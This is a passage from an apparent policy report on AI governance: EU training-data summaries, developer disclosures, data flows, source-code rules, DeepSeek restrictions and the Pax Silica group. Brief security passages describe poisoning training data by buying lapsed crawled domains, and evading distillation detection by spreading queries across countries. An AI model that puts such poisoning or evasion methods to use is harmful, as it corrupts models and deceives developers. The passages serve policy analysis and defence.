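The Council of Europe convention has stronger wording on personal data. Under Article 11, each state "shall adopt or maintain measures" to ensure that privacy rights and personal data are protected throughout the life of an AI system, and that individuals have effective safeguards. This covers training data because the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) includes data collection and processing as part of a system's life.

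The word "maintain" greatly reduces what the article requires. According to the report, a state can comply by keeping an existing law instead of passing a new one, and administrative or non-binding measures may also count. A country that already has a decent data protection law could therefore ratify the convention without changing how developers collect training data. The article would matter more in a country without such a law, but that country would still choose its own measures.

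States also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private developers or take "other appropriate measures", which according to the report can include voluntary ones. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

The convention exempts research on unreleased systems, but the drafters write that once a system becomes available, it would "in principle" have to comply, including in its design and development. A developer therefore could not permanently avoid Article 11 by collecting personal data for training before release, though by then the model would already have been trained on it.

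The national security exclusion has no such time limit, and it applies regardless of who carries out the activity. If an intelligence agency hired a private company to train a model on intercepted messages, the state could leave the whole project outside the convention. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. That is a little too harsh, because the activities must still comply with international human rights law, and the convention still covers ordinary police work and dual-use systems insofar as their purpose is not national security. But the convention does not give anyone outside the state the power to decide whether a project really concerns national security, so these limits depend heavily on the state's honesty.

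These commitments are not yet binding on anyone, because only the EU has ratified the treaty. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories also include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan.

### The privacy regulators' statement

Canada and Japan signed the convention in February 2025 at an event linked to the Paris AI summit. On 11 February, also in connection with the summit, the data protection authorities of Australia, France, Ireland, South Korea and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on trustworthy data governance for AI. The summit's main declaration, released the same day, has no clause on training data.

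The regulators committed to developing a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for using personal data to train AI, and of safety measures that are proportionate to the use. They also promised to monitor AI's technical and social effects, reduce legal uncertainty for developers, and work more closely with the authorities for competition, consumer protection and intellectual property. The choice of lawful grounds matters in practice because a developer that needs each person's consent can use almost no web pages, while one that can rely on its own legitimate interest can use many of them with safeguards.

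The statement set no deadlines and created no new law, so it also does poorly on the six questions. It still had an advantage over the summit text, because the regulators that signed it already enforce privacy laws at home and can apply a shared interpretation without their parliaments' approval. Ireland's participation is particularly useful, since many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The British regulator, which is independent of the government, signed on the day the British government refused to sign the summit declaration. A small group of regulators could evidently agree on a subject that the heads of government had left out. The United States has no general federal privacy regulator to join them, and China's authorities did not take part, so the statement did not involve the home regulators of most frontier developers.

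### What the EU summary must contain

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, including providers that release their models free of charge. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what counts as sufficiently detailed. Unlike action 11, the rule makes clear who must comply, and it has a standard form, a deadline, an enforcer and a penalty. The maximum fine is the same as for inadequate security. New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027.

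The form covers all stages of training, and the required detail depends on where the data came from.

Developers have to name and link to their "large" public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text or images, that they used. They can describe smaller datasets in general terms. A developer with fifty equally sized public text datasets would not have to name any, since each would make up only 2%. Developers may not split up a large dataset to get below the threshold.

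For pages that the developer crawled itself, the summary must give the crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of sites, and the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list could account for most of the text, because large sites have far more of it, but an author's personal website would probably be missing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether developers should count each type of content separately or together. In a combined list, video sites could crowd out news sites because video files are so big.

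Trade secrecy limits disclosure most for data from private sources. A developer that has bought licences from rights holders only has to say so and tick the types of content. The Commission reasons that the rights holders already know, since they signed the contracts. However, journalists whose newspaper sold its archive may not know. Developers must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. They can also keep the proportions of their data mix secret and give its total size as one of three broad bands. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the largest training set in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

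A developer must also disclose whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other products. If it trained on the output of another company's model, it must name that model if it is on the market. The form is therefore one of the few official texts that deal with distillation, though a company that had distilled a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms would have an obvious reason not to disclose it.

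### A short invented summary

The following entries are for an invented model, Heron 2, from an invented company, Larkfield. They are about as detailed as the template requires.

| Part of the form | Larkfield's entry | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Size of text data | More than 10 trillion tokens | Whether it is 11 trillion or 100 trillion |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, snapshots from 2019 to 2025, with links | Which pages survived filtering |
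| Licensed data | Yes: text and images | Who sold it |
| Other private datasets | Not publicly known; English-language books and business records, some with personal data | Which books, whose records, and who supplied them |
| Crawled data | LarkBot, January 2023 to March 2026; obeys robots.txt; list of 400,000 domains attached | The other 3.6 million domains |
| User data | Yes: text from our chatbot | Whose conversations, and how many |
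| Illegal content | Keyword filters and automatic classifiers | How much they missed |

A novelist could search the list for her publisher's website. If it is there, she knows that Larkfield copied something from the site and used at least some of it. But if Larkfield got her novel from the private collection of English-language books, she cannot find that out from the summary, even though it is meant for people like her.

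Someone who described an illness on a patient forum could learn that Larkfield crawled the forum, but not whether it kept that post. Larkfield might also have obtained the post through Common Crawl, in which case its list would not have to include the forum. Because the Common Crawl snapshots are named with exact dates, the person could search them for the post.

A safety researcher would learn the least from the template. Its section on illegal content covers material such as child abuse images and terrorist propaganda, and the template excludes data choices that affect a model's capabilities. Papers on making viruses more transmissible are usually legal, so Larkfield need not disclose whether it removed them. The template also has no question about examples planted in the training data. But a researcher who knew that someone had tampered with a certain Common Crawl snapshot could see that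 Larkfield had used it.

### What developers actually publish

For several months after the rule took effect, the leading companies published no summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 in November with only very brief descriptions of their training data, as Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Tech Policy Press suggested that the companies were exploiting a legal grey area, because the duty already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

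That explanation fits what happened next. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries. By early December it had found 80, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public list it maintains. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent now have them too.

The lab also grades each summary using the method of Blankvoort and colleagues, who divided the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives its contact details. Each answer earns zero, half a point or a full point, and important questions count for more. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and another for usefulness (how easily people can find and understand it).

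| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, one C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The August review helps explain the low grades. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No developer listed the websites it crawled, although this is the most useful item on the form for many rights holders. Some used noncommittal phrases, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its own on a general help page about the AI Act.

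These grades do not measure compliance, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that volunteer more. A lawful summary can therefore lose points. One person scored each document and another checked the result, which is less reliable than two people scoring it separately. A summary can also get a high grade while giving very little information. Bria AI got a B+ and an A in the January assessment for a model trained only on licensed data, which the template lets a developer describe by ticking a few boxes.

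The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but do not have one. Fourteen are Google's, and another is GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in. Whether some of these models need their own summary depends on what counts as a separate model. Google publishes one document for a whole family of models. OpenAI may not need a separate summary for Sol if it is a variant of a model that already has one, and the lab was unsure about this case. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that developers might present new releases as updates of old models to get the longer deadline.

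The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models, from training data to effects on users. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had introduced new indicators and added companies that had never taken part. Companies met only about 20% of the data indicators in 2023, and training data was still among the subjects they disclosed least about in 2025.

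IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, far ahead of the others, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists four IBM models without an EU summary. A company can evidently publish a lot about its models without filling in the EU's form, so appearing on the lab's list does not mean a company is among the most secretive.

### The dispute over secrecy

Developers used to be more open about their training data. OpenAI published the exact composition of GPT-3's dataset but nothing comparable for GPT-4, a change that Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes to competition. California now has a law on training data disclosure, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were general and omitted dataset details that companies regard as commercially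 sensitive.

The EU form does not require developers to disclose their data mix, which they have a good competitive reason to keep secret. A rival that knew how much code, mathematics and fiction went into a leading model could skip many expensive experiments. Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold a list of crawled websites, since competitors crawl the same web and a site's owner can often already see a crawler's visits in the server records. The owner cannot see whether the copied pages went into a model, which the summary is supposed to show.

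Lawsuits probably matter at least as much, though a company has little to gain by admitting it. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found no crawled domains listed in Anthropic's summary. None of the summaries the lab reviewed in August mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in AI training lawsuits. A lawyer would understandably advise a client not to publish evidence for the other side. But under the AI Act, one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders and others "exercise and enforce their rights", so a developer that withholds sources to avoid claims defeats that purpose.

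Security is a more legitimate reason for withholding this information. If a developer published the web addresses it crawls, an attacker could buy one that had lapsed and fill the site with text for the next crawl to collect. Details of the filters would help the attacker even more, by showing what kind of text would get through. This risk justifies keeping the filters confidential and perhaps delaying publication of parts of the website list, but not withholding which version of Common Crawl was used, since that version is already public and an attacker can no longer change it.

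Summaries from the Swiss AI Initiative and the French company Pleias received some of the best grades, which shows that filling in the form properly is practical. But these developers have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google, because their models are further from the frontier and their commercial secrets are worth less to rivals.

Even a perfect summary of training data would not satisfy many rights holders. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces the American and European rules partly to academics who promoted data disclosures as "nutrition facts for AI". Shoppers who dislike what is on a food label can buy something else, but a novelist who finds her work in a model cannot remove it. She also needs to know whether her own book was used. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that the template may disappoint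 people who want to identify and license specific works. The AI Office checks whether the developer has completed the form and does not investigate individual works.

The Commission recommends a partial solution. A rights holder could ask a developer whether it had crawled a particular website missing from the published list, and the developer would answer in good faith. This would reveal much less to competitors than a full list, and an attacker would have to ask about one site at a time. But the recommendation is voluntary and covers only websites, so the novelist still could not ask about a private collection of books.

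## Cross-border data flows, data localisation and source code

The AI agreements leave cross-border data transfers to trade deals and privacy laws, so a developer could complete the EU's summary of training data correctly and still break the law by sending some of the data to a country where the law doesn't allow it to go. Since 2025, governments have also argued about common principles in a UN working group. Negotiators and legislators mostly had shops, banks and social networks in mind when they wrote the trade deals and privacy laws, so it takes some work to see how the rules apply to a frontier model.

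### Why the summits leave data flows to others

Using a frontier model often involves sending data abroad. If a bank clerk in Jakarta pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot, the text may go to a server in Virginia, and the developer may keep it to train later models. Training data goes wherever the developer has enough chips. The weights also cross borders if the developer runs the model in a data centre abroad to be closer to its customers.

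The officials who draft AI declarations can do little about cross-border data flows, data localisation or source code. For example, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already determines when personal data may leave the EU, and a communiqué could not change that. Summit hosts also have much less to bargain with than trade negotiators, who can offer lower tariffs to a government that accepts a data rule it dislikes. That government then has a reason to keep its word, because the tariffs could come back.

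Negotiators have disagreed mainly over three rules. A free-transfer rule bars governments from preventing companies from sending data abroad for business, usually with an exception for aims such as privacy. Data localisation laws require data to be kept in the country, with varying strictness. Some require a company to keep a copy in the country but allow other copies to be sent abroad. Others require the data to be stored only in the country, as India's central bank has done for payment data since 2018, and the strictest require it to be processed there too. For a chatbot, a processing requirement is much more demanding than a storage requirement, because the company has to run the whole model in the country rather than just store conversations on disks there.

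The third rule bars a government from making foreign companies hand over their source code (the instructions that programmers write and can read) as a condition of selling in its country. Software companies want the rule because they fear that code they hand over will reach a local rival.

### Data free flow with trust

Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust" at Davos in January 2019. Slides from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quote his plan for World Trade Organization (WTO) negotiations on a regime covering "non-personal data, needless to say". That scope would have excluded most of what people type into a chatbot, though the declaration that followed also dealt with protecting personal information.

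Abe launched the negotiations, called the Osaka Track, at the G20 summit that June. The Japan Times (2019) reported that twenty-four governments signed, but India, Indonesia and South Africa did not. Scroll.in's *G20 summit* adds Egypt to those that refused. According to New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the signers included the EU, the United States and China, and they committed to promoting international rule-making on the subject.

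China's signature is surprising. According to Third World Network, an organisation critical of such trade rules, China had sided with India and South Africa against Japan and Australia during the drafting of the G20 leaders' own declaration. Palit (2019), at a research institute in Singapore, also found China's position on data flows close to that of the governments that refused to sign. But signing committed China only to promoting rule-making. It kept a say in the rules without having to change its law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data in China.

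According to the Takshashila Institution's *What does refusal to sign the Osaka Track mean for India?*, India refused because officials regarded data as national wealth to be kept within the country and wanted to understand what free flow would mean before agreeing to it. Palit notes that India had joined South Africa earlier that month in asking the WTO to end a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Hoping to tax digital imports would also have given India little reason to help make them easier.

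The phrase "with trust" was ambiguous. An American company could take it to mean that data can move unless someone shows a danger, while a European regulator could take it to mean that data must stay until someone shows the transfer will be safe. India has since moved some way towards the American reading. Its 2023 privacy law allows companies to send personal data to any country the government has not restricted, although stricter rules for particular industries, such as payments, still apply.

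### The American withdrawal of 2023

On 25 October 2023 the United States, until then the strongest supporter of free-transfer rules, dropped its demands for WTO rules that would protect data flows and prohibit localisation and source-code reviews. Lawder (2023) reported in *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* that the first Trump administration had made the proposals in 2019, and that the Biden administration withdrew them to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies. In a statement quoted by the trade law centre at NCCU (2023), a Taiwanese university, the US Trade Representative said that countries were reconsidering their approaches to data and source code and needed "enough policy space for those debates".

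Public Citizen, an American consumer group, linked the withdrawal directly to AI in *U.S. Decision on WTO E-Commerce Talks Today Is a Welcome Step*. It said the change brought trade policy into line with President Biden's AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. It worried that a future law requiring companies to open their algorithms to inspection might violate a trade agreement signed years earlier.

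Business groups objected strongly, arguing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023) that governments make cyberattacks easier when they force companies to disclose source code. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* points out that Congress had approved the old objectives by large majorities, including 385 to 41 in the House. The security argument has some force, since a regulator's copy of the code could also be stolen. It applies less well to the bans on localisation, which also limit what a government can do about personal data in a rival state.

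About 90 WTO members were in the talks when the United States withdrew its support, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). The organisers, Japan, Australia and Singapore, published a text in July 2024 that left out the three disputed rules and dealt with easier matters such as electronic signatures, spam and customs duties on electronic transmissions. *Facilitation of Safe, Secure, and Trusted Data Flows*, by the Indian group IT for Change, notes that the text's only obligations on personal data are soft ones to make national laws more compatible over time. The United States did not support this text either, partly because it wanted a broader security exception.

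The WTO text therefore neither protects a company that wants to process prompts abroad nor stops a government from demanding a model's source code. Negotiators dropped these subjects because a powerful participant would not accept them, much as happened with the summit declarations. But the trade negotiators could pursue them elsewhere.

### What American trade deals now require

Under the second Trump administration, the United States has revived much of its earlier programme through bilateral deals, in which it can offer tariff relief. In July 2025 Indonesia, which had refused to sign at Osaka, agreed to recognise the United States as providing adequate data protection, so that personal data could be transferred there. USTR's *Presidential Tariff Actions* lists further agreements, including one with El Salvador from January 2026.

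Jordan's reciprocal trade agreement with the United States requires it to ensure that data can flow to the United States without obstruction and to recognise American privacy rules as adequate under Jordanian law, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The New Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the U.S. and Jordan* (2026). A regulator would normally study a foreign country's protections before calling them adequate, but Jordan has promised the result in advance. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the Commission's findings that American protections were adequate, and the Commission had to negotiate a third arrangement.

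This means a Jordanian hospital could send patient records to an American AI model without Jordan's regulator first having to approve American law. If the regulator later discovered that the developer was training on those records, it might still act against the developer. Stopping all such transfers would be much harder, because Jordan would risk its access to the American market.

The agreement with Taiwan also covers cross-border data flows and source code, according to a summary from Thomson Reuters. On 13 March 2026, Ecuador signed an agreement that prohibits it from requiring American companies to transfer source code as a condition of entering its market (Digital Policy Alert, *United States and Ecuador signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026).

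Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has banned or restricted deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, such as health records on more than 10,000 people. The United States therefore accepts that some data should not reach some governments, but the bilateral deals make it harder for the other country to restrict data flows to the United States for the same reason.

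### Could a regulator still inspect a frontier model?

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, has one of the best-known source-code clauses. Article 19.16 bars member countries from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by someone from another member country as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

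Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron 2, is American, and a Canadian regulator wants to know whether Heron 2 is dangerous. The regulator could start by asking the model questions, including whether it will help with a cyberattack. This requires no source code, so Article 19.16 would not stop Canada from making such testing a condition of sale.

The regulator might then ask for the weights, which are produced by training rather than written by programmers. The clause does not mention them. Larkfield could argue that weights contain an algorithm, but the clause protects algorithms "expressed in" source code, and weights are not source code. Canada would probably win this argument. That result is a little strange, since the clause would protect the code but leave the model's most valuable part open to a government demand. A broader ban on forced technology transfer could close the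 gap, because weights are surely technology. Thomson Reuters notes that the Taiwan agreement includes protections against such transfers as well as protections for source code.

A law requiring every developer to deposit its training code before release would probably breach the ban on making access to source code a condition of sale. But if Heron 2 broke into a Canadian company's systems, an exception would let the regulator demand source code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it protected the code from unauthorised disclosure.

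Whether the exception covers routine inspection is debatable. Canada could argue that an annual examination of Heron 2 is specific because it concerns one named model, but Larkfield could reply that a rule applying to every model every year is not specific. The exception also refers to making code available to a regulatory body, so Canada would have a weaker case if it required Larkfield to give the code to a private auditor. Canada could reduce that risk by having the auditor work for the regulator.

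The USMCA also has wider exceptions. Its digital chapter does not apply to government procurement, so Canada could insist on seeing the code of any model it buys for its own use. Each country may also take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A country could credibly use this exception to defend inspecting a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but it would be a weak defence for checking whether a model screens job applicants fairly.

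Losing routine access to source code might not make it much harder for a regulator to judge a model's dangerous abilities. The training code shows how a model learned but little about what it learned, so tests of the model's behaviour are usually more informative. The code matters more for checking the ordinary software around the model. If a developer says that it can shut a model down or that it logs every request for the weights, as some of the safety and security commitments would require, an inspector may need to read the code to be sure.

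### The UN working group on data governance

The UN has tried to start a discussion that includes the countries with the least bargaining power in trade talks. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. Paragraph 48 asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance. The group may recommend principles, ways to make national data systems work together, ways to share the benefits of data, and options for safe and trusted data flows across borders.

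The working group has 54 members, half of them governments and half from business, universities, civil society and the technical community. China, India and the United States have seats, as do people from Microsoft and Alibaba, according to *Working group on data governance at all levels*, from UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body. Indonesia and Egypt are also members, so the group brings together the leading AI powers and three of the four countries named above as refusing the Osaka Track, which no bilateral trade deal can do.

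Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* describes how members disagreed about the group's purpose from the start. At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States said that data governance was a national matter, consistent with state sovereignty, and that the group should exchange information and help countries build skills instead of writing universal principles. It also opposed references to the UN's development goals, which Brazil, Canada, Indonesia and several others wanted to keep. The US appeal to sovereignty is hard to reconcile with the Jordan agreement, in which the United States decided for Jordan whose privacy rules were good enough.

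Members also disagreed about how the group's report should record differing views. Many wanted to include these views where consensus failed, but the United States insisted that all members approve even the summaries of dissent. Under a compromise reached in July 2025, the group will try to agree on a description of its differences. If it can't, the chair will write a balanced note that presents the views without identifying a majority or a minority, so readers may not be able to tell how many members opposed a proposal.

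The working group's members received a first full draft of the report for their meeting in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). Afterwards they were "still far from reaching a consensus", according to *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026) by DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses. The final draft was due on 31 August, but the group planned to meet again on 8 and 9 September, and UNCTAD's *8th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026) lists another meeting on 4 and 5 November to continue preparing the report.

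The earlier plan was to submit the final report in October, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in September 2025* (2025), but the group had evidently not finished by early November. It may not have missed its formal deadline, because the General Assembly session it must report to runs until September 2027. The report's recommendations would not bind any government.

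The draft at least connects data rules with AI. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes its statement that "AI systems depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". One of the Partnership's staff is a vice-chair of the group. The Partnership wants the report to distinguish data used for training from data that users send to a finished model. Sending data abroad for training is harder to undo, because data is hard to remove from a trained model. No rule in the trade deals described above makes this distinction, and adding it would be an improvement. The Partnership also warns that developers may move training to countries with weak protection, but it does not want uniform rules for data flows because it thinks they could deepen existing inequalities.

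### How governments restricted DeepSeek

In January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reached the top of app-store rankings. According to its privacy policy, the company stored users' data in China. Within weeks, regulators and governments had begun to restrict DeepSeek, each under its own law.

| Authority | Date | What it did | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | GDPR; DeepSeek had not properly explained what it collected and why |
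| Australia's Department of Home Affairs | 4 February 2025 | Told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek products | Security rules for government systems |
| South Korea's privacy commission | 15 February 2025 | Got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads, until 28 April | Personal Information Protection Act |
| Berlin's data protection commissioner | 27 June 2025 | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | GDPR rules on transfers abroad, using the EU's Digital Services Act |
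| Czech government | July 2025 | Banned DeepSeek from public administration | Warning from the national cyber security agency |

Italy acted first because DeepSeek's companies answered the regulator's questions by saying that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, although Italians were using the service. In South Korea, the company admitted that it had not paid enough attention to local law, and cooperated. The Korean commission found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had passed users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, changed its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores after ten weeks.

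The Berlin case came closest to being purely about data flows. The EU had not recognised China's protections as adequate, so DeepSeek had to show that European data would be about as well protected in China as in the EU. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that it had not, because Chinese authorities have wide powers to obtain data from companies. European law puts the burden of proof on whoever sends the data, so Kamp did not have to prove that an official had read anyone's conversations.

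A typical rule protecting free data transfers would have changed little. Italy, South Korea and Berlin were enforcing privacy laws, and the exceptions in such rules are meant to allow that, provided that regulators treat other foreign companies the same way. The Australian and Czech bans applied to government systems, and trade agreements generally leave governments free to decide what runs on their own systems.

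A common standard for transfers could have helped more. If these countries had agreed on what a chatbot company must disclose and when it may send prompts abroad, DeepSeek would have had one set of requirements to meet before launch. Regulators could also have shared their findings. South Korea published its results in April, but when Berlin's regulator asked DeepSeek in May to comply or withdraw, it was applying a different law and had to assess the transfers again. A common standard might not have kept the app available, however, because no contract or privacy policy could override the powers of the Chinese state.

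None of these rules is well suited to DeepSeek's weights, which the company had published for anyone to download. Microsoft began offering the model on its own cloud service in the same week that Italy acted against the app. Customers who used Microsoft's version sent no prompts to DeepSeek. The privacy concern was about where DeepSeek's service sent data, so running the model on other servers could remove that concern. The model might still have hidden weaknesses or give biased answers wherever it ran, and someone would have to test for those.

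### The case for and against localisation

Police have a practical reason to want data stored in their own country. If a suspect's conversations with a chatbot are on a foreign server, investigators may have to ask the other government for help and wait for months. A local copy is easier to get with a local warrant, but that easier access also makes localisation dangerous in a country whose police arrest journalists. Governments can instead agree to let each other's investigators send requests directly to companies, as the United States and the United Kingdom have done.

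The sovereignty argument is about who makes the final decisions. According to DENIC, France and Germany defined digital sovereignty in June 2026 to include "final decision-making authority" over one's own processes, and denied that this meant protectionism. A hospital that depends on a foreign AI service could lose access to it in a trade dispute, and keeping the data in the country would make it easier to switch providers. India's idea of data as national wealth is weaker, because copying data does not take it away from its owner, and storing it domestically does not create a company that can use it. A government could still use control over access to bargain for payment or a share of the benefits.

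Protection from foreign governments is probably the most persuasive reason for data localisation, but this protection depends more on who controls the server than on where it is. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order a company subject to their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. They can therefore demand European records held on an American company's server in Frankfurt. *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 1 December that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had directed American envoys to counter growing concern about the law. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, but encryption protects conversations with a model less well because the model normally has to work on readable text.

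Localisation would protect against foreign access only if a local company, or at least one outside the foreign government's control, ran the service. Most countries have no such company for frontier models. They could run a model with published weights on local machines, as Microsoft's customers did with DeepSeek's, but it might be less capable.

Cost is the most obvious objection to requiring local data centres. A large country may be able to demand a data centre full of AI chips, but if a small one does, the developer may leave. American policy could add to the cost. Hindustan Times reports that President Trump has vowed to tax American companies that build data centres in other countries, though without explaining how. One government could then require a company to build a local data centre while another taxes it for doing so.

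Local processing also makes the weights harder to protect. If ten countries require a developer to process prompts within their borders, it must keep working copies of its model in all ten. If each site had a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%, and a single theft is enough to expose the model. The real numbers are unknown, and a careful developer could keep its newest models out of the weaker sites. But strict localisation still conflicts with strong protection for weights. Requiring only a local copy of users' data avoids this problem, though it creates an extra copy of the data to guard.

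Data localisation rules can also make attacks harder to detect. Someone trying to steal a model's abilities through distillation might open accounts in twenty countries and send a modest number of questions from each. A developer that could compare the logs might notice the pattern, but if it had to keep each country's logs in that country, it might see only twenty ordinary customers. Governments could exempt security logs from localisation while limiting how long companies keep them and what else they use them for. India, the United States and the EU could agree on that without settling their larger dispute about data.

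## What governments and companies want

Governments talk about AI security mostly in terms of supply. They want chips, minerals, electricity and access to the best models, and they worry that a rival could cut them off. The United States and China also want to control who gets their leading models, but they do this mainly through their own export laws, and the texts they sign with other governments add little.

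Whether a government signed a text is an imperfect guide to what it wants. It may sign to please an ally, or miss a signing because its internal approval came too late. Of the four texts compared in the table, only the New Delhi Declaration came from a summit open to all.

| Government | New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Pax Silica, since December 2025 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 |
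|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, leads the group | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU | Yes | Yes, since June 2026 | No | Not on the day |
| France | Yes | Critical of it | Yes, host | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, founder | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, founder | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes, host | Yes, since February 2026 | No | Yes |

### American aims

Pax Silica is a US-led group of governments that want to secure the supplies AI depends on. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) describes the group as covering critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. The signers say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies"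 and will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, according to the Lithuanian government's copy of the founding text. Countries that join can therefore hope for American chips and models but are not promised them.

The Trump administration also wants other countries to regulate AI lightly. At a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, it launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Nearly three dozen countries committed in the declaration to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, said, "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026).

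By August the administration was preparing to ask for more than agreement on policy. The State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signers of the June declaration to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Because the declaration was about growth, signers might reasonably have been surprised that signing it counted as choosing a side.

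The US government wants to sell AI abroad while controlling who gets the best of it. Its AI exports programme aims to offer foreign buyers complete packages of technology from groups led by US companies, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The administration has also used export controls on AI chips and, more recently, on models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. GPPi calls the administration's use of these controls somewhat erratic.

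The US administration controls exports of a model, so it clearly thinks it matters who has the weights. Judging by its conduct, it is probably reluctant to write this into a summit text because it prefers to act alone. It can already regulate American developers, and an international promise would give foreign governments a say in how it does so. The American position on data fits this explanation, since the bilateral trade deals ask other countries to let data flow to the United States while a US rule restricts sensitive data going to China.

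### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, at a retreat that Helberg convened. They were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the group expected to have 24 members by the end of June. Fewer than half that number signed the declaration on its first day.

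The signers of the San Francisco Declaration agree that economic security is fundamental to national security and that protecting AI supply chains requires coordination. They also give two definitions of what needs protecting, which the summit declarations never did. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises both from the State Department's release.

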